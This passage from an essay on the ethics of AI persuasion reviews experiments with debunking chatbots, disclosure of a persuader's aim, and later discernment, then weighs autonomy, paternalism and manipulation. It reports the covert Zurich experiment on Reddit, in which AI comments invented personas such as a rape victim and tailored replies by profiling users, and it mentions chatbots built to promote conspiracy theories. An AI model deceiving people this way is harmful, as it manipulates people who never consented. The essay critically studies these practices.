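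The subject probably matters too. People learn little from being told that an AI is trying to change their mind if it is already contradicting their theory, but they can more easily mistake a chatbot that lists facts about housing policy for a neutral source. The choice of facts also matters more for a policy, which usually has real advantages and drawbacks, than for a factual question such as whether a rod held out the flag on the moon.

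It is less clear whether being right helps. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with GPT-4.1 about an economic misconception they held, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. The model's instructions were to argue for the consensus among academic economists and to stay truthful. Some participants first read that its training data leaned toward sources favouring the opposing party, and saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

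Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4. After the warning with the photograph, it fell by 0.86, or 28 percent less. People who saw this warning wrote more and argued more. A warning can therefore reduce an AI's influence even when the AI argues truthfully for a well-supported view. The reduction was smaller than in the policy experiment, but the comparison is rough because this warning was about political bias rather than an aim to persuade.

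Stronger evidence might also help an argument stay persuasive after disclosure, and debunkers usually have plenty of it. The policy experiment gives this idea little support. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr split their policies into halves by persuadability, disclosure reduced the effect by 7.6 points in the more persuadable half and 6.2 points in the less persuadable half. If weak evidence were the problem, the drop should probably have been larger in the less persuadable half. However, persuadability is only a rough proxy for good evidence, and all 60 policies had been fairly persuasive before.

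Wording and subject together seem the most likely explanation. To test this, researchers could show some people only the aim of a debunking AI and others its full instructions, then do the same with an AI that promotes a conspiracy theory. If disclosure weakened the promoting AI's effect much more than the debunking AI's, requiring disclosure would favor accurate beliefs over false ones. None of these experiments made that comparison.

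### The secret experiment on Reddit

The people whom Ballot and colleagues deceived had agreed beforehand to take part in studies involving deception, and they learned the truth afterwards. Users of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, had no such warning.

From November 2024 to March 2025, a University of Zurich team posted AI-generated replies on Reddit's r/changemyview from dozens of accounts to see whether the replies could change people's minds, according to Willison (2025) in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*. Team members reviewed the replies before posting them. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* puts the number of replies at more than 1,700.

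The AI posed as various people, including a male rape victim who played down his trauma and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, according to Vice's *AI chatbots secretly ran a mind control experiment on Reddit*. A separate bot scanned users' profiles to help tailor the replies.

The users knew that whoever replied would try to change their minds, because that is the forum's purpose. But they didn't know that they were talking to a program, that it had invented the experiences it described, or that researchers were studying them. The invented experiences fail the publicity test most clearly. A reader might reasonably give weight to a survivor's account of his own trauma, but would have no reason to do so once told that a program had made it up.

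The researchers eventually told the forum's moderators what they had done. eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users* reports that they apologised for breaking the rule against AI-generated comments but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. The moderators told users in April 2025 and called the experiment "psychological manipulation", according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*.

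Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university at first stood by its approval of the study, though the principal investigator received a warning. Reddit's top lawyer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and said the company was considering legal action. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the university then said that it was investigating and that the results would not be published.

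### How good is the publicity test?

If people are still persuaded when they know a speaker's aim, the speaker didn't need to hide it, but the argument may still be unfair. Everyone knows that a charity's advertisement with a starving dog is meant to raise money. Many people give anyway, although the picture doesn't show how the charity spends it. Similarly, an AI could announce that it wanted to convince someone that the council had burned down the library, then mention only the facts that support the rumour and leave out the library's faulty heater. A careful listener would allow for some bias, but she still wouldn't know about the heater.

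If an AI persuades people less once they know its aim, that doesn't prove it was manipulating them either. The AI that corrected economic misconceptions had the same instructions to be truthful whether or not people had read a warning, so the warning made its arguments less persuasive but no less fair. A disclosure can also persuade people, and someone who wanted to protect a falsehood could use a photograph like the one of Altman to discredit an accurate source.

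People also have good reason to be wary of someone who is trying to persuade them. An advocate can find three suggestive facts for many false rumours, so the three facts about the library should persuade a listener much less once she knows that the speaker is arguing for one side. Some of the people who read the policy chatbot's instructions may have discounted its arguments for this reason.

If so, part of the chatbot's original effect came from people thinking it was more neutral than it was. People may make that mistake without any encouragement, so the persuader isn't always to blame. But the policy chatbot was instructed to hide its aim, which helps to keep the mistake in place. The 2024 debunking AI had no such instruction, and the result from *Just the facts* suggests that announcing its aim would have reduced its effect by a few points at most.

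## Are people better able to judge for themselves afterwards?

Suppose the woman who doubted the moon landing now accepts that a rod held out the flag. A week later, a friend sends her a photograph that supposedly shows a film crew on the set, and she has no chatbot to ask. If she looks for the picture's source before deciding whether to believe it, she may have learned something about judging claims. If she has no idea how to assess it, the conversation corrected one belief but didn't improve her ability to judge others.

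Discernment is the ability to tell true claims from false ones without help. Lower belief in falsehoods doesn't prove that discernment has improved, because someone who starts doubting everything will also believe fewer falsehoods. Suppose a man rates his belief in a false theory at 60 and in a true one at 80, a gap of 20 points. If his ratings change to 40 and 80, the gap has doubled and he is telling the theories apart better. If they change to 40 and 60, the gap is the same and he has only become more doubtful. Researchers therefore have to test people on both true and false claims, including claims that the AI never discussed.

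### A month with a persuasive chatbot

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, did this with news photographs and captions, half of them real and half made by AI. They recruited 105 adults in the United States and Britain. Of these, 67 completed all three sessions, held two weeks apart, and passed the attention checks. Each session had three stages:

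1. People judged four items on their own.
2. They discussed the same four items with GPT-4o, which could search the web and argued for the correct answer, and then judged them again.
3. They judged four new items on their own.

While people were using the chatbot, their accuracy on the items they discussed with it rose by 21 points on average. But on the new items at the end of each session, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Nearly all of this decline came from people mistaking fakes for real items.

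The judgments people made at the start of each session better measure what they had retained from earlier sessions. These were 6.8 points less accurate in the last session than in the first, but the interval ran from a fall of 15.3 to a rise of 1.7, so accuracy may not have declined. Rani and colleagues suggest that the steeper fall in accuracy right after the conversations came partly from short-term dependence on the AI or from tiredness, and that people partly recovered between sessions.

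The study has no group that did the same task for a month without AI. People may have been bored by the third session, or the last set of fakes may have been harder. The researchers used only 49 items, and each person judged just four at each stage. The results show no sign that people learned to spot fakes, but these limits make them weak evidence that the AI made anyone worse. Spotting an AI-generated photograph is also a different skill from weighing the evidence for a conspiracy theory.

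Some participants thought they had learned a lot. The researchers classed 18 of the 67 as people who began sceptical and grew more confident in the AI. One wrote at first that the AI had taught them nothing, and a month later that it had taught them to check a story against several credible sources. That is good advice, but the group's overall accuracy gives little reason to think people were applying it.

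### What happens with a comparison group?

Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026), in *Althea*, tested 961 Americans on claims about politics, health and international affairs. One group received an AI's verdict with its evidence, and another explored the evidence with the AI's guidance. A third group checked the claims without the AI, and a fourth read unrelated news. Ten days later, participants judged five new claims without help.

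| What people did first | Correct right afterwards | Correct on new claims ten days later |
|---|---|---|
| Received the AI's verdict and evidence | 84.0% | 60.8% |
| Explored evidence with the AI's guidance | 83.5% | 58.7% |
| Checked the claims themselves | 73.2% | 77.1% |
| Read unrelated news | 59.1% | 61.4% |

The AI gave people an immediate advantage of about 25 percentage points over those who had read unrelated news. That advantage did not carry over to new claims, but the AI groups did not do significantly worse on them than the news group either. The researchers assigned these three groups at random, so the result is better evidence than the month-long study about whether AI help damages people's judgment, at least after one session.

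Even the corrections mostly faded. On claims people had already seen, the AI groups' advantage shrank from about 27 points to 8 or 9 in ten days. The effect of the 2024 debunking dialogues lasted much longer.

The people who checked claims themselves did best later, but this comparison is less reliable because the researchers recruited them separately and only 46 percent returned, compared with 67 to 75 percent of the other groups. Churina and colleagues calculate that dropout alone can't explain the advantage, but these people had also practised under the same conditions as the later test. They liked their second session least of any group. The researchers also cite earlier work in which searching alone made people more likely to believe false claims.

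A chatbot that asks questions might teach people more than one that only gives a verdict. Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, tried such a chatbot with about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore. The claims were real photographs with false captions. The chatbot led people through five steps, such as comparing the picture with the caption and checking the source, and asked a question at each step before giving its verdict.

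Right afterwards, these people's discernment was about a tenth of a standard deviation better than that of a group that received no fact-check, but a week later the advantage had gone. The chatbot group's score had fallen by 0.10 points more than the comparison group's on a five-point scale, a difference not quite statistically significant. Jaidka and colleagues think the decline is real and suggest that in India the chatbot may have made people worse at judging claims it never discussed. But the chatbot group had started about 0.07 points ahead, so most of its extra decline was the loss of that lead. One analysis of the American sample also pointed in the opposite direction. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that a single conversation builds skill, though it is only weak evidence of harm.

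### Why did belief fall in theories that nobody discussed?

The strongest evidence for a wider benefit is that the 2024 dialogues also lowered belief in other conspiracy theories. This may be because people reasoned better, became less suspicious in general, or trusted the AI more and guessed how it would respond to the other theories.

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* reports a test of whether a debunking dialogue affects how people judge a later event. In July 2024, the researchers gave the dialogue to some people who held conspiracy theories about the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Two months later, a gunman hid on Trump's property, and prosecutors charged him with attempted assassination. The researchers surveyed 270 of the original believers about this second event. Those who had received the debunking dialogue had about half the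 odds of saying that only a powerful few would ever know the truth about it, compared with those who had not.

The second test followed the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. About a month later, the debunking dialogue made no significant difference to conspiracy beliefs about a new event, a shooting at a church in Michigan. Belief in general conspiracy claims, such as the idea that hidden groups control world events, was 3.3 points lower, but this difference shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for which participants had returned.

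The AI argued differently in the two experiments. Little was known about the man who shot at Trump, so the AI relied less on facts and more on general advice, such as waiting for evidence and checking sources. This advice applies equally well to the next event, which may be why the effect carried over more clearly. Two events are far too few to establish that, and people were also already less inclined to see a conspiracy in the church shooting.

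Other results make it seem less likely that the dialogues improve people's reasoning. About 12 days after the first 2024 experiment, participants answered questions about how willing they were to revise their beliefs in light of evidence. According to *Just the facts*, people who had been through a debunking dialogue scored almost exactly the same as those who had talked about something else. Because participants were rating themselves, the scores could miss a real gain in skill.

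More trust in AI can't fully explain why debunking dialogues lowered general conspiracy belief. In the 2026 experiments by Costello and colleagues, dialogues promoting conspiracy theories raised trust even more than debunking ones did, but they also raised general conspiracy belief.

A general change in suspicion fits these results best. The survey about the second Trump incident measured suspicion fairly directly, since it asked whether the truth would stay hidden before almost anyone could know it. Being less suspicious probably makes someone more accurate if most of the conspiracy theories she believes are false, but it would have made her less accurate about MKUltra, which was real. To find out whether the dialogues improve judgment, researchers would need to include enough true conspiracies in the follow-up to see whether people still recognise them.

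### Asking instead of telling

*Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks* reports an experiment by Marco Meyer and colleagues with a chatbot that did not argue. Street epistemology is a way of talking to people about how they came to hold a belief and how reliable that route was. The researchers surveyed 2,036 Americans in April 2024 and picked out a conspiracy theory that each person believed fairly strongly, ideally one they had rated about 8 out of 10. They then randomly assigned people to one of three tasks:

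- chat with "Chip", a version of GPT-4 that asked about their reasons and their doubts
- write down their reservations about the theory
- write down their reasons for believing it.

A separate group wrote down reservations about an ordinary belief about food, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism.

Belief fell significantly in every group, and the groups did not differ significantly. Judging by the published regression, it fell by roughly 0.4 points out of 10 after a chat with Chip and by about 0.65 after people wrote down their reservations in a text box. None of the tasks had a significant effect on the third of participants most inclined to believe in conspiracies.

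Some or all of this fall may be due to regression to the mean rather than reflection. Every group reflected on something, so there was no comparison group that simply rated the same belief twice. If reflection was responsible, it lowered belief in ordinary claims about as much as in conspiracy theories, which looks more like general doubt than better judgment.

Telling people the facts changes their minds more than Chip does. Chip's effect is about 4 points on a 100-point scale. In *Just the facts*, debunking dialogues lowered belief by 10.9 points in one experiment and 14.6 in another. In the second experiment, belief fell by 1.4 points after an unrelated conversation. A single tailored message without a conversation lowered it by 11.8 points. The comparison is rough because the studies used different people and questions, but the gap is large.

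Asking questions might still leave people with something more useful. One man told Chip that the financier Jeffrey Epstein was murdered to protect his associates. When asked how he came to believe this, he said there had always been "chatter", and that undeniable proof would change his mind. He learned nothing about Epstein's death, but he had practised asking where a belief came from and what would count against it, and he could ask the same about any other theory. The woman who learned about the flag gained a solid fact, but perhaps no method for judging other claims.

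Nobody has tested whether people like this man go on to ask such questions by themselves. Rani and colleagues found that people whose chatbot had asked more guiding questions were better at spotting fakes on their own, and that those whose chatbot gave the answer at the start were worse. These are correlations selected from many that the researchers checked. The chatbot with five steps also asked questions, but people gained no lasting skill from it, perhaps because it still chose the questions and gave the verdict.

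Meyer and colleagues argue that their method respects people's autonomy and avoids manipulation. The method avoids made-up facts, and participants knew that Chip would only ask questions. But Chip's instructions were to guide people toward contradictions in their beliefs, and they didn't include looking for contradictions in the official account. Questions can steer people too, and the researchers acknowledge that someone could use the same method to weaken true beliefs.

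### Does it matter if people learn no skill?

A debunking dialogue doesn't disrespect a person's autonomy merely because it leaves her no better at judging the next claim. People would know very little if they could rely only on what they had investigated themselves. Someone who looks up a battle in an encyclopedia doesn't become a historian. A patient who relies on a radiologist doesn't learn to read X-rays, but nobody thinks the radiologist has wronged her.

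The objection would be much stronger if the dialogue weakened an ability she already had. One session probably doesn't weaken it, judging by Churina and colleagues' randomly assigned groups. Regular use over months, which is closer to how many people use chatbots, might weaken it, but no one has tested this with a proper comparison group.

What she comes to rely on also matters. The patient has reasons to trust her radiologist apart from how the appointment went. Readers can catch each other's oversights in an encyclopedia because they all see the same article, whereas a chatbot answers each person privately, and whoever runs it can change its instructions overnight. One participant in the *Althea* experiment worried about coming to depend on AI for fact-checking and added, "I would have to fact check the AI."

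It may be enough for people to know when to check what a chatbot tells them, just as a patient who can't read her own X-ray should still be able to tell when to ask another doctor. They could check by opening one of the chatbot's sources, asking for the best evidence on the other side, or putting the question to a different chatbot. The experiments mostly tested whether people could judge claims, not whether they had become better at deciding when to check the AI.

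## Does moving someone toward the truth respect their autonomy?

Whether a debunking dialogue treats people well depends on what respect for their autonomy requires, and philosophers have understood autonomy in several ways.

The most demanding idea of epistemic autonomy is complete self-reliance, accepting only what one has found out for oneself. Bullock, in *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*, agrees with critics that nobody could live up to this and that it isn't an attractive ideal. A less demanding idea is that a belief is someone's own if she would endorse it after considering it in light of her other beliefs and values. Bullock puts more weight on personal sovereignty, a person's claim to decide whether anyone interferes with her, which she can have even if she reasons badly.

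### Mill's bridge and the truth pill

Suppose a mother won't let her son have the measles vaccine because she believes that health officials are hiding deaths from it. She wants him to be healthy, so correcting her false belief would help her do what she already wants. One might therefore think that moving people toward the truth serves their autonomy almost by definition.

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagines a man about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe, when there is no time to warn him. Mill thinks a passer-by may seize the man and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one desires and the man doesn't desire to fall into the river.

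Mill allowed this only in narrow circumstances. If the bridge is merely risky, only the man can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk, so others should warn him and then let him go. Mill made exceptions for children, people who are delirious, and anyone too excited or absorbed to think properly. In a conversation there is nearly always time for a warning, so the example supports giving the mother evidence but nothing more forceful. Mill also listed persuasion among the things people may do to someone for his own good.

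The argument is weaker for the woman who doubts the moon landing, since she isn't about to do anything dangerous. She probably wants her beliefs to be true, and Mill relied on a similar assumption when he defended compulsory labels on poison, writing that the buyer "cannot wish not to know" what the bottle contains. But people sometimes do wish not to know. Bullock describes Daphne, who may have as much as a one in four chance of having a child with Tay-Sachs disease, a fatal inherited illness. She takes a genetic test, becomes pregnant, and then decides she doesn't want the result. Her doctor knows she doesn't carry the trait and is worrying for nothing. Bullock thinks the doctor would probably be justified in telling her. If so, it's because the benefit outweighs her choice, which the doctor would still be overriding.

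Suppose someone slips a pill into the mother's coffee, and it makes her believe, correctly, that the vaccine is safe. She then takes her son to the clinic. Hardly anyone would say that the person who slipped her the pill respected her autonomy, even though her belief is true, serves her aim, and is one she would probably endorse if asked. Bullock gives a similar example, in which someone plays physics lectures to a sleeping person, who wakes up knowing quantum mechanics. She thinks the sleeper could rightly complain even if he had wanted to learn the subject.

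The pill is objectionable partly because it gives the mother no reasons for her new belief. If her sister asks what changed her mind, she has nothing to say. A pill that also gave her accurate knowledge of the vaccine trials would let her defend the belief, and give it up if the trials turned out to be flawed. But she still would have had no chance to ask a question or refuse. If she had knowingly taken the pill herself, as a student might before an exam, most of the objection would disappear. The truth of the belief can't make up for the original pill's lack of reasons or for the lack of her permission.

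### Being free to weigh the reasons

Perhaps, then, only the process matters. On this view, persuaders respect people by offering reasons they are free to weigh and reject, whatever they end up believing. This explains why the pill is wrong and why the newspaper reader who defended the White House in good faith after Watergate wronged nobody. The debunking dialogues also meet this standard fairly well, since participants could argue back, and most still leaned toward their theory at the end.

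An accurate but one-sided argument is a harder case. The woman who heard three suggestive facts about the library fire was free to weigh them, and did so correctly. But the speaker had already done much to determine her conclusion by leaving out the other seven. Mill expected more of people who argue in public, and praised those who state their opponents' views honestly, "keeping nothing back which tells, or can be supposed to tell," in their favour.

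Nobody can meet that standard literally in eight minutes, and one-sided argument isn't always unfair. A prosecutor leaves out the case for the defence, but the jurors know she is a prosecutor and another lawyer will speak next. They need a fair chance to hear the strongest evidence on both sides.

In the 2024 dialogues, the AI had to answer the evidence that participants had written down, so participants in effect acted as lawyers for their own theories. This works well enough when the theory is false and the believer knows the usual arguments for it. It could fail badly when the theory is true, if the believer doesn't know the best evidence for it. For example, a story from his uncle might lead someone to suspect that the CIA experimented on people in search of mind control. An AI could point out flaws in the uncle's story and never mention the documents that prove the programme existed.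 The conversation would then leave him worse off, even though he was free to weigh everything he heard.

Freedom to weigh the reasons is therefore not enough. The selection of reasons also has to be reasonably fair, or the listener has to know she is hearing one side and be able to find the other.

### When good reasons are an insult

Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that offering someone even good reasons can be paternalistic when it comes from distrust of her ability to decide, conveys that distrust to her, and intrudes on a matter that is hers to settle. In one of Tsai's examples, a father wants his daughter to go to law school instead of studying philosophy. He overwhelms her with reasons for studying law because he doesn't trust her to make the right decision. Even if every reason is good, he insults her by suggesting that she couldn't have thought of them,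 and he gives her so many that she has little room to think for herself.

A debunking AI that makes dozens of claims in a few minutes resembles this father in some ways. Still, supplying a missing fact is usually less insulting than telling someone how to live. A stranger who tells you your train has been cancelled isn't questioning your intelligence. The mother who fears the vaccine may be reasoning well from bad information, and an AI can correct the information without implying anything about her judgment. It is more likely to insult her if it lectures her on critical thinking, or if someone sends it only to people a program has marked as conspiracy believers.

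*Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* agrees with Tsai that rational persuasion can be disrespectful, but argues that the wrong lies in persuading people against their will. Suppose the daughter says that she has decided and asks her father to stop, but he carries on because he enjoys arguing. He wrongs her even though he trusts her completely. This account is easier than Tsai's to apply to a chatbot, which may have no opinion of the person. The company that runs the chatbot can find out whether someone wants the conversation, and can make the chatbot stop when they say no.

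It isn't always wrong to persuade someone who hasn't asked for it. We can warn people that a bridge is about to collapse without waiting for them to ask. Keeping quiet can also be an insult. In *The Ethics of Persuasion*, which is about moral disagreements, Galley (2026) treats offering people reasons as an essential way of recognising them as rational agents. Relatives who change the subject whenever an uncle mentions chemtrails spare him an argument, but they may also have stopped thinking of him as someone who could change his mind.

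### Interfering for the sake of someone's beliefs

If rational persuasion is paternalistic at all, Bondy (2024) argues, it is *epistemically* paternalistic. Ahlstrom-Vij (2013), in *Epistemic Paternalism*, gives the best-known account of this. As Bullock sets it out, a practice has to meet three conditions:

- It interferes with people's freedom to conduct their inquiry as they see fit.
- It does not consult them about whether they want the interference.
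- Its purpose, or one of its purposes, is to make them epistemically better off, for example by giving them more true beliefs.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave the standard example of epistemic paternalism in 1991. A judge may keep a defendant's past crimes from a jury without asking the jurors whether they agree. Ordinarily, people should base their beliefs on all the relevant evidence they can easily get. But jurors who learn that a man is a convicted burglar may give this too much weight and convict him of a burglary he didn't commit, so they may get closer to the truth with less evidence.

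Ahlstrom-Vij defends such practices by pointing to our overconfidence. People make predictable mistakes in reasoning but also overrate their ability to reason, so they tend to think that intellectual advice is meant for others. A juror may feel sure that he could hear about the earlier burglaries and put them out of his mind. If help with reasoning is voluntary, many of the people who need it most will turn it down. The same problem affects debunking chatbots. Costello and colleagues thought it "quite unlikely" that many entrenched believers would choose to talk to one.

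Ahlstrom-Vij accepts that overconfidence doesn't justify every sort of control. He imagines a government that controls the schools and the news completely enough to remove anything misleading. Its citizens might be very well informed, but there would be powerful reasons against giving any government that much control. He therefore requires that the other reasons bearing on an interference support it or at least not count against it.

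Bullock objects that this requirement is hardly ever met, because a competent adult's sovereignty is always a reason against interfering with her inquiry. Bullock would instead weigh the benefits of interfering against the harms. But then the epistemic paternalist has to explain why better beliefs are valuable enough to outweigh the loss of sovereignty, and Bullock sees problems with both of the obvious explanations.

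If true beliefs are valuable because they make people's lives go better, falsehoods can sometimes be valuable for the same reason. A government might keep people away from drugs by exaggerating the dangers, a doctor might relieve pain with a sugar pill, and an overly flattering view of oneself may protect against depression. Anyone who interferes for the sake of people's welfare would therefore sometimes have to make those people's beliefs *less* accurate. If knowledge is instead valuable in itself, it seems too slight a good to justify much interference. Most people would think, for example, that the sleeper's right to be left alone is more important than the quantum mechanics he learns from the lectures.

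This objection is strong against paternalism about beliefs that make little difference to a person's life. It is weaker in the vaccine case, where the truth matters to the mother for her son's sake, and in the jury case, where the main reason for withholding evidence may be justice for the defendant. Mistakes in both cases hurt someone else, and preventing harm to others isn't paternalism. The jury example is therefore weaker support for interfering with people purely for their own good than it first appears.

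Leaving out evidence also has a drawback that a well-meaning persuader can easily miss. Suppose an AI wants to convince a woman that nobody burned down the library on purpose, so it doesn't mention that the council met the developer that month. She reaches the right conclusion about the fire. But she is also deciding whether to vote for a councillor who promised to report all such meetings and never reported this one. The AI has withheld a fact that mattered to a decision it didn't know she was making. To avoid this, it would need to know the truth about the fire and a lot about her other beliefs and plans.

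### Could autonomy require some paternalism online?

Some philosophers argue that respect for autonomy can call for paternalism in online media. In April 2019 Facebook announced Click-Gap, which compared a website's traffic from Facebook with its traffic from the rest of the internet. A large gap suggested that the site's owners were exploiting Facebook's ranking and that the site had not earned a reputation elsewhere, so Facebook ranked its posts lower. Users could not switch Click-Gap off, and it was partly meant to make them better informed.

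The argument for such measures rests on the idea that people's beliefs are their own when they would endorse them on reflection. Most people want accurate beliefs. If a mother came to fear a vaccine because an unreliable site had gamed the ranking, she probably wouldn't endorse her fear once she knew that. Click-Gap makes this less likely, while leaving her free to choose whom to follow and what to post. So it protects her autonomy, even though Facebook applies it regardless of what she wants.

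This argument is persuasive about ranking. Every feed has to show something first, and nobody chose to have the most cunning websites at the top. But the argument relies on a broad definition of paternalism, which covers any measure imposed for people's epistemic good regardless of their wishes, whether or not it interferes with them. On Ahlstrom-Vij's definition, which requires interference, Click-Gap might not be paternalism. The claim that autonomy requires paternalism is therefore less paradoxical than it sounds. It also gives little support for using a persuasive chatbot to change the mother's beliefs one by one. And "you would agree if you thought about it" is a risky justification when the people using it never have to find out whether she would.

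Philosophers disagree about how far institutions should go to counter false claims. Buzzell (2023), in *The Ethics of Cognitive Security*, largely dismisses the worry that defending a country's information environment is objectionably paternalistic. He compares it to looking after the natural environment, because everyone depends on both and nobody can keep either healthy alone. Aird (2025), in *Fighting falsity*, considers harsher measures: censoring false claims and removing people's platforms. He thinks they might work but that no institution could use them safely. Adding a link to an opposing view carries less of this risk, because it gives readers another set of reasons without taking any away.

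### Have conspiracy believers already lost their autonomy?

A defender of more forceful methods might reply that there is no autonomy left to respect. If someone believes a conspiracy theory so firmly that evidence can't change his mind, he may be more like Mill's delirious man than an ordinary pedestrian. Shevchenko (2022) similarly argues in *Epistemic paternalism and akrasia* that epistemic akrasia can justify paternalism. Akrasia usually means weakness of will, as when someone smokes while believing he shouldn't. Epistemic akrasia is a similar failure in belief, such as accepting views that contradict each other.

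The debunking experiments are good evidence against the general claim that believers are beyond reasoning. In *Just the facts*, counterevidence had much more effect on believers than friendly insistence did, which we wouldn't expect if they were unable to respond to reasons. Costello and colleagues also looked at the tenth of participants with the strongest general tendency to believe conspiracy theories, who endorsed nearly all of the 15 listed. In the originally published figures, this group's belief in the focal theory fell 9.1 points more after a debunking dialogue than after an unrelated one, with an interval of 2.7 to 15.4. One participant, who had been wondering about the Illuminati, called the AI's answer the first that "made real, logical, sense," which sounds as if they had wanted reasons and not been given good ones.

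The participants were people who take surveys, so the results can't rule out that some committed activists are unreachable. The idea that a believer's situation can damage his autonomy is also partly right. If a man gets all his news from a forum whose moderators ban anyone who disagrees, he can't weigh reasons he never hears. The remedy is to let him hear them. His isolation is a poor reason to give him the pill, which would only replace one source he can't question with another.

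Deliberate persuasion can respect autonomy, because a persuader with a goal can still leave the decision to the listener, and people who govern their own beliefs need others to tell them when they seem to be wrong. The extreme view that *any* deliberate attempt to change a belief violates autonomy would condemn the mechanic who shows a customer her worn brake pad and the friend who explains how burning jet fuel affects steel. People could then learn only from accidents and from speakers who didn't care whether anyone believed them. Objections to deliberate persuasion make more sense when they are about something specific, such as hiding the aim, selecting the facts unfairly or refusing to stop.

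### What the participants agreed to

All the participants in the 2024 experiments were paid volunteers who gave informed consent. Afterwards, the researchers told them about the limitations of AI models. A university ethics committee had judged that the studies carried minimal risk.

Participants consented to take part in a study, which isn't quite the same as consenting to have an AI try to change their minds, especially if nobody told them beforehand that this was the aim. But they had agreed to a conversation of limited length, they could leave, and someone was responsible for what happened to them.

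None of this carries over to the public. A person who types a question into a search engine hasn't signed a consent form, doesn't know that a conversation is about to start, and will get no explanation when it ends. The consent of 2,000 survey-takers can show that a method is safe enough to offer to other people, but it doesn't count as those people's consent.

### A chatbot, a search answer and an uninvited reply

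Costello and colleagues proposed two ways to bring debunking to people who wouldn't seek it out. When someone searches for terms related to a conspiracy theory, an AI could answer with accurate information tailored to the search and invite a response. AI accounts on social media could also reply to people who share inaccurate conspiracy theories, to benefit both the poster and other readers. Ahlstrom-Vij's conditions help compare these proposals with a chatbot that people choose to use.

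| | Chatbot someone seeks out | AI answer to a search | Uninvited reply on social media |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Has the person agreed?** | Yes, if its purpose is clear | To an answer, but not to a debate | No |
| **Does it interfere with inquiry?** | No | Only if it crowds out other results | Not in the usual sense |
| **Whose beliefs is it for?** | The user's | The searcher's | The poster's and the onlookers' |

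The chatbot is the easiest to defend. People who visit a site called DebunkBot have a good idea of what they will find there, so talking to it isn't paternalism on any of these accounts. A general-purpose chatbot is harder to defend if its operator has secretly instructed it to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Someone who opens it to ask about the moon landing hasn't asked for a conversation meant to change her mind.

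A search answer falls in between. People who search for the flag on the moon may be believers, students with homework, or novelists who want to know what believers say. A good librarian would answer the question, point to the sources and ask whether they wanted to know more. An AI answer could do the same, and if it only offers a discussion, the searcher can accept or ignore the offer. It interferes if it pushes the other results so far down that the novelist can't find the hoax theories she wanted. *Escaping Paternalism Book Club Part 5* gives Rizzo and Whitman's list of distinctions for telling troubling interventions from harmless ones, including whether people invited the intervention and whether they are in a competitive or a monopolistic environment. An unrequested debate is more troubling on a search engine that nearly everyone uses than on one with many competitors.

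The uninvited reply is the hardest to justify, though it may not count as epistemic paternalism on Ahlstrom-Vij's definition, because the poster can still read and write whatever he likes. The objections from Tsai and from *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* fit it better, because he didn't ask for the AI's opinion and the AI corrects him in front of his friends.

But he did post in public, so he can expect some disagreement. If his post accuses a named nurse of faking deaths, a reply is justified for her sake whether or not he welcomes it. Onlookers may benefit too, but Aird warns that arguing with someone in public can go badly enough to make bystanders lose knowledge they already had. An AI account could also answer every post he writes, long after a human critic would have tired.

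An AI account could avoid much of this by saying what it is, linking to the evidence once and asking whether the poster wants to talk about it. Many people would say no or not answer, including some of the overconfident people Ahlstrom-Vij has in mind. If they can refuse, some will keep a false belief that a longer argument might have changed. When the belief endangers nobody else, that seems better than having an AI keep arguing with people who have asked it to stop.

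## What separates these dialogues from manipulation?

An AI that stops arguing when someone asks it to can still manipulate the people who let it continue. Philosophers have more exact accounts of manipulation than the broad definition that has been enough so far, and these disagree about some of the conversations in the experiments. Three kinds of conversation bring out the differences:

- **Accurate debunking.** The AI argues against a false theory with true facts, such as the rod that held out the flag on the moon.
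- **Promotion with invented evidence.** The AI argues for a false theory and makes things up, such as laboratory tests showing that aircraft spray chemicals on people.
- **Promotion with true claims.** The AI argues for a false theory by choosing which true facts to mention, as in the example of the library fire.

### Four accounts of manipulation

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) is the source of the definition Kong cites, that manipulation is covert influence that exploits people's weaknesses as decision-makers. Influence is covert in this sense if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily notice it by trying to work out what was affecting her. An app that learned when a customer was usually tired and saved its offers for those hours would fit this definition well.

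Guilt trips fit badly with the view that manipulation is hidden, because they can happen in plain sight. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, takes an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. A father who thinks New York is dangerous keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes there on holiday. She feels so guilty that she cancels the trip, although she can see exactly what he is doing. In a nastier example from Moti Gorin, a man who wants a promotion drinks in front of his rival, a recovering alcoholic, offers her drinks, and is open about hoping she relapses.

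Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum don't accept that such cases are manipulation. They argue that pressure the victim can't resist is coercion, and that a victim who can resist but doesn't has made her own decision, for bad reasons. This seems wrong about the recovering alcoholic, because her rival exploited her addiction without threatening her or offering her a reason to consider. Klenk adds that if manipulation had to be hidden, it would stop being manipulation as soon as the victim noticed. A car salesman who played on every buyer's vanity in the same way would then have manipulated only the buyers who didn't notice.

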